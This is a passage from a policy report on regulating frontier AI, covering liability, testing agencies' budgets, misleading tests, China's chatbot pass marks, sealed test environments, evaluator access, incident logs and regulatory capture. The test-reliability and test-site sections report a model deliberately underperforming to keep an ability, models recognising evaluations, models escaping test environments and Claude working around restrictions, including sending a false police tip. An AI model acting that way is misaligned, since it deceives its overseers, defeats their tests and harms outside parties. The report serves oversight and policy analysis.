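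| Tier in the July text | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier |

Small companies have more reason to worry about fine-tuning someone else's very large model. The bill counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later modifications, so a start-up that adds a little training to a downloaded model might still fall into the lowest tier.

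The thresholds may let too many companies avoid the stricter rules. A laboratory with $8 billion from investors and no sales would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model. If it used the model only internally, it would have no release to report on and would have to give the government little beyond reports of serious incidents. A revenue test suits laws that aim to spare small businesses, but it is a poor measure of danger.

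The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training let developers build dangerous models that fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Leaving it to the courts

Another objection is that the law already punishes carelessness. A company whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, and this should make it careful without verifiers or frameworks. The argument has some force for ordinary accidents, because developers know more about their models than officials do, and liability leaves them free to find the cheapest precautions.

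Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm to society is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $20 million a year on prevention, when up to $500 million would be worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer would want someone to test the model before setting a price.

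Victims also have trouble proving carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. The state disclosure laws help a little, because a developer that broke its own published framework would find it harder to convince a jury that it had been careful. But neither California nor New York lets an injured person sue for a breach of its rules, and the penalties go to the state.

SAFE would change the burden of proof by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital would apparently have to prove that the agent did it and what the damage cost, but not that the developer was negligent. Patients whose operations were cancelled might have a harder case, since the agent attacked the hospital and not them.

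## What a testing regulator needs

SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER all assume that somebody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. That takes money, specialists, good tests, a secure place to run them and access to the company's systems. Congress could grant the access with one paragraph of legislation, but the rest would take years to put in place.

### Money and staff

The US testing centre, called CAISI until its latest renaming, has a tiny budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from House members, says the centre received $10 million of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11 million and reports that the administration requested $28 million for the following year. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratories as a whole by 14 percent. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for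 AI safety* (2026) still gave the centre's budget as $10 million.

| Body | Resources | Main task | Can it demand access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million to $11 million a year | Testing frontier models for dangers to national security | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year, plus a further £120 million | Testing frontier models and researching safeguards | No |
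| AI Office (EU) | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Yes |
| FDA drug programme (US) | About $2.1 billion a year | Approving medicines and monitoring them after sale | Yes, companies must supply the evidence |

The British plan comes from the technology department, DSIT (2025). The extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state how many years the money covers. The European staff numbers come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the FDA figure comes from Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

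The FDA's drug staff also inspect factories and monitor thousands of medicines already on the market, so CAISI does not need $2.1 billion. The British institute is a fairer comparison because it does a similar job to CAISI's, with about eight times CAISI's budget.

Some tests would be hard to afford on CAISI's budget. In the earlier example, a model helps 14 percent of novices grow a virus, and the company's limit is 10 percent. A tester would need about 390 novices to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the model is over the limit. Suppose each novice works with a harmless substitute for the virus and costs $5,000 in pay, supervision and laboratory time. The trial would then cost almost $2 million, nearly a fifth of the centre's yearly budget.

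Specialists are hard to find even when there is money to pay them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office needs people with European citizenship who are willing to move to Brussels. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission must give the office adequate staff and money, but this legal duty does not guarantee enough applicants. Britain has hired faster. Its AI Security Institute had about 250 employees by August 2025, two years after its launch, and now has more than 100 technical staff. Governments can offer researchers early access to unreleased models, but they cannot match AI companies' pay. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each.

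The American centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The director who took over in the spring resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but it would not prevent staff from leaving.

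### Why tests can mislead

Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the model needed more attempts, better tools or clearer instructions. For example, if a model finds a working cyberattack in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A tester who allows only one attempt will probably conclude that the model is bad at hacking, even though a criminal could have it try many times overnight.

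*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes other ways to get more out of a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools and a memory. A model that does more of its computing when it answers might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that takes 10^26 in another design. It could therefore fall below the European and Californian thresholds.

A model may also do worse on a test on purpose. In 2024, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of multiplication problems. When the model read in a document that a high score would lead its developer to remove its arithmetic ability, its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent, even though nobody had told it to do badly.

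A model has to recognise a test to behave differently in it. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Humans scored 0.92. Later models are probably better at telling them apart.

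Car regulators have faced this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars in ordinary traffic. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

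AI testers can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour in use, or build tests from real conversations so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests. They can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was not showing. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it treated the task as a possible test, but Ansari cautions that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. None of these methods can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

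### China's written pass marks

Even with perfect measurements, somebody has to decide what result is good enough. China has put its decision in writing. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment first. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set out what the chatbot must achieve, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document includes these requirements:

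| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

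The company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them. The internet regulator then reviews the results and can put its own questions to the chatbot. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

The two limits on refusals are well designed. A chatbot that refused every question would meet the 95 percent requirement but fail the 5 percent one, so a company can't pass by making its product useless. An engineer can also tell from the table whether a chatbot passes, which nobody can do with the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy.

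Much of the assessment is political censorship, however. The committee lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. A chatbot should still answer some questions about China's political system and history, so it cannot refuse to discuss politics entirely. Other risks on the list, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator. The list contains little about the cyberattacks and biological weapons that CAISI looks for.

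The pass marks can also miss a chatbot's failure on a single risk. For some risks, the bank needs to contain only 20 questions out of 2,000, so a chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to all 20 and still score 99 percent. A regulator worried about a rare but serious danger would have to set a separate pass mark for it.

### A safe place to test

Testing can itself cause harm, as it did in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that such incidents increased pressure on governments to regulate AI.

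In October Anthropic disclosed a wider set of problems. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

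Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes escapes less likely but the tests less realistic. Testers will learn less about how an agent behaves on the web, and the agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial.

A good test site therefore needs convincing copies of real websites and staff who control every connection to the outside. They should watch the model while it works, be able to cut it off, and keep logs so they can trace anything that gets out and warn whoever it reached. Kornbluh suggests that the law could require companies to test dangerous models in sealed environments, as laboratories do with deadly pathogens. Such a rule should cover government testers too, since the 19 unauthorised actions in July happened during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

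### Access and independence

The British institute can test models before release because companies cooperate with it, and they could stop. The EU also depended on companies to offer access until its power to demand it began in August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports, for example, that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements to give access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

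American aviation relies much more on people inside a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of an aircraft manufacturer carry out some official checks on the agency's behalf.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI | Delegated engineers at Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | METR | Their own organisations | Boeing |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | That of an employee |
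| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No right to publish |
| Official authority | None | None | Could approve work for the FAA |

By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for its 737 MAX, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after false sensor readings activated MCAS, and 346 people died. Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 percent of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

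The outside evaluators who test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are more independent than Boeing's engineers, because they have another employer and can publish what they find. But the FAA could refuse to certify the 737 MAX, while no company needs METR's approval to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators and could stop inviting them. OpenAI also has the right to request delays, and a warning published three months late may describe a model that millions of people already use.

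The licensed auditors that FRONTIER proposes would save a regulator work, but the regulator would still need its own engineers who can tell when an auditor has missed something. In the Boeing case, the FAA had delegated so much that few of its own people could have noticed how MCAS had changed.

### Learning about problems after release

A regulator also needs staff to handle incident reports. They have to pick out the urgent ones, get companies to preserve the evidence, and work out whether several reports have the same cause. They then have to pass their findings to someone who can order a repair or design a new test.

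Logs of an incident may be deleted before a regulator can investigate it. According to documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google kept its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. If a customer's software harms somebody in January and the person complains in June, the records may be gone. Keeping all logs longer would help investigators but put more private conversations at risk, so a regulator might instead require companies to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they learn of an incident.

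Ansari assessed twenty methods of monitoring, checking or restricting AI in use, such as tracing a request to a customer's account and switching a system off. Large providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. Regulators could therefore ask for many of these methods soon, at least from companies that cooperate. None of the methods works adequately against a technically capable state that runs the system itself. People who retrain a downloaded model can also remove the restrictions built into it.

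People must also be willing to report problems. American pilots and mechanics can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI regulator could offer engineers similar protection. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking harm from AI. Without common definitions, a company that reports every minor fault would look more dangerous than one that reports only deaths.

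### An ombudsman for people harmed by AI

Incident reports help the regulator prevent similar incidents, but they don't compensate people who have already been harmed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the government consider setting up an AI ombudsman like those in other sectors.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service shows how this could work. A customer complains to the bank first and can then take the case to the ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman obtains the bank's records and decides what would be fair. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank has to comply. Financial companies pay for the service through a levy and case fees.

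A woman whose sickness benefit stopped because of a fraud score could use an AI ombudsman in the same way. She would not need to have a lawyer or know how the software works. The ombudsman could obtain the score and the case file, and order a human review or a payment. It would not have to decide whether the software was safe for everyone else.

But she would still need to at least suspect that software was involved. An ombudsman who handles complaints one at a time could also fall far behind. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) mentions software at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims over three years. In such a case the ombudsman should be able to alert a regulator with the power to suspend the software.

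### Countries with few specialists

Most countries can't hire a hundred AI specialists, but they can test systems for particular local uses. Uduimoh and colleagues show how this might work in Nigeria. In March 2026, the country's central bank ordered financial institutions to install automated systems against money laundering and fraud. Banks have 18 months to comply and other institutions have 24. The central bank requires a yearly audit once the systems are running, but doesn't require any particular test before an institution buys one. Copying the list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act would not fill this gap, because the list excludes software that detects financial fraud.

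Uduimoh and colleagues wrote 150 messages in the style of Nigerian bank alerts and scams, then asked six inexpensive AI models to label each one as safe, suspicious or a scam. With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8 percent of the legitimate messages. The researchers then gave the models instructions that named Nigerian institutions and described local fraud. Meta's Llama 3.3 now flagged only 6.1 percent of the legitimate messages but missed about a quarter of the scams. xAI's Grok 3 Mini did best overall, flagging 9.1 percent of legitimate messages and missing 3.4 percent of scams. A bank that relied on the usual safety benchmarks would not have learned about these errors, because those benchmarks contain no Nigerian bank alerts.

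The models' answers cost less than $2.50 in total, but that excludes labor, which is most of the cost. A local fraud expert reviewed every label, which led to 24 corrections. In a separate test of whether the models would write scams themselves, one person scored 2,880 responses, which would take 24 hours at 30 seconds each. A central bank could still easily afford this testing.

Only 66 of the test's messages were legitimate, so Llama's 6.1 percent amounts to four mistakes, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 15 percent. The researchers wrote every message in English, although Nigerian fraudsters also use Pidgin. A bank would need to repeat the test on the model it planned to buy, with a larger sample of real messages.

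Uduimoh and colleagues want the central bank to require test results as part of its existing rules. Lower-risk systems would only have to show that they can tell local scams from genuine messages. Others would also have to show that they refuse to write scams, and an outsider would have to verify fraud detection systems. The African Union could maintain a shared collection of tests, to which each country would add its own banks and languages.

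This would not reveal whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. Smaller countries will probably have to rely on larger ones to find that out, so it matters to them whether the larger ones publish their findings. ABC News reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its findings.

### Observing first and regulating later

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer writing as prof serious thinks governments should focus on noticing harm and reacting quickly. Rules based on guesses about a new technology may outlast the reasons for them and protect established companies from competitors. They can also prevent the experiments that would show whether the guesses were right, so the uncertainty that justified the rules remains. Prof serious proposes an observatory with technical experts and access to data and reports of incidents and near misses.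 It could go directly to authorities with the power to restrict a particular use or order changes to a system.

Much of this is compatible with testing. The observatory would need the same experts and access as a testing regulator, and prof serious accepts that evidence from tests should allow action before anyone suffers harm. Public use can also provide evidence that a laboratory can't. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes three million conversations without a serious failure to show that such failures happen less than once in a million conversations, and a popular chatbot has three million conversations in a day.

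The approach suits products whose mistakes are visible and easy to correct, such as software that writes advertisements. It is much less suitable if the first clear evidence of a problem would be a disaster, or if nobody can withdraw the product, as with an open-weight model. It also assumes that someone will notice the harm, so with hiring software the observatory would have to run its own tests or get employers' records.

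### The risk of capture

A regulator can gradually come to serve the companies it oversees, even without bribery. Political scientists call this capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim found that staff were too deferential to the banks. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Anthropic's comparison between METR's staff and bank examiners is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

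Several features of AI testing agencies make capture more likely. They hire from the companies they test because the experts work there. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI. The companies also offer resources that governments want. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials who depend on such a gift may be reluctant to offend the donor.

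The American centre also has a conflict in its mission. NIST (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, among the centre's priorities. An agency with that task has a reason to play down bad results. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a new agency.

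Kornbluh wants an expert AI agency with its own source of funding, so that politicians cannot underfund it. The money could come from a levy on developers. This creates some risk, since drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug programme and critics say the fees make the agency too eager to please the companies. But a compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law gives companies less influence than a fee they negotiate. Kornbluh also wants Congress to set deadlines for the agency's rules. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules would take effect, so companies would gain nothing by persuading officials to delay.

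None of this would make an American agency fully independent of the White House, because the Supreme Court, as Kornbluh notes, has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Publishing test results would at least let outsiders notice if an agency became too lenient. In August, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its own.
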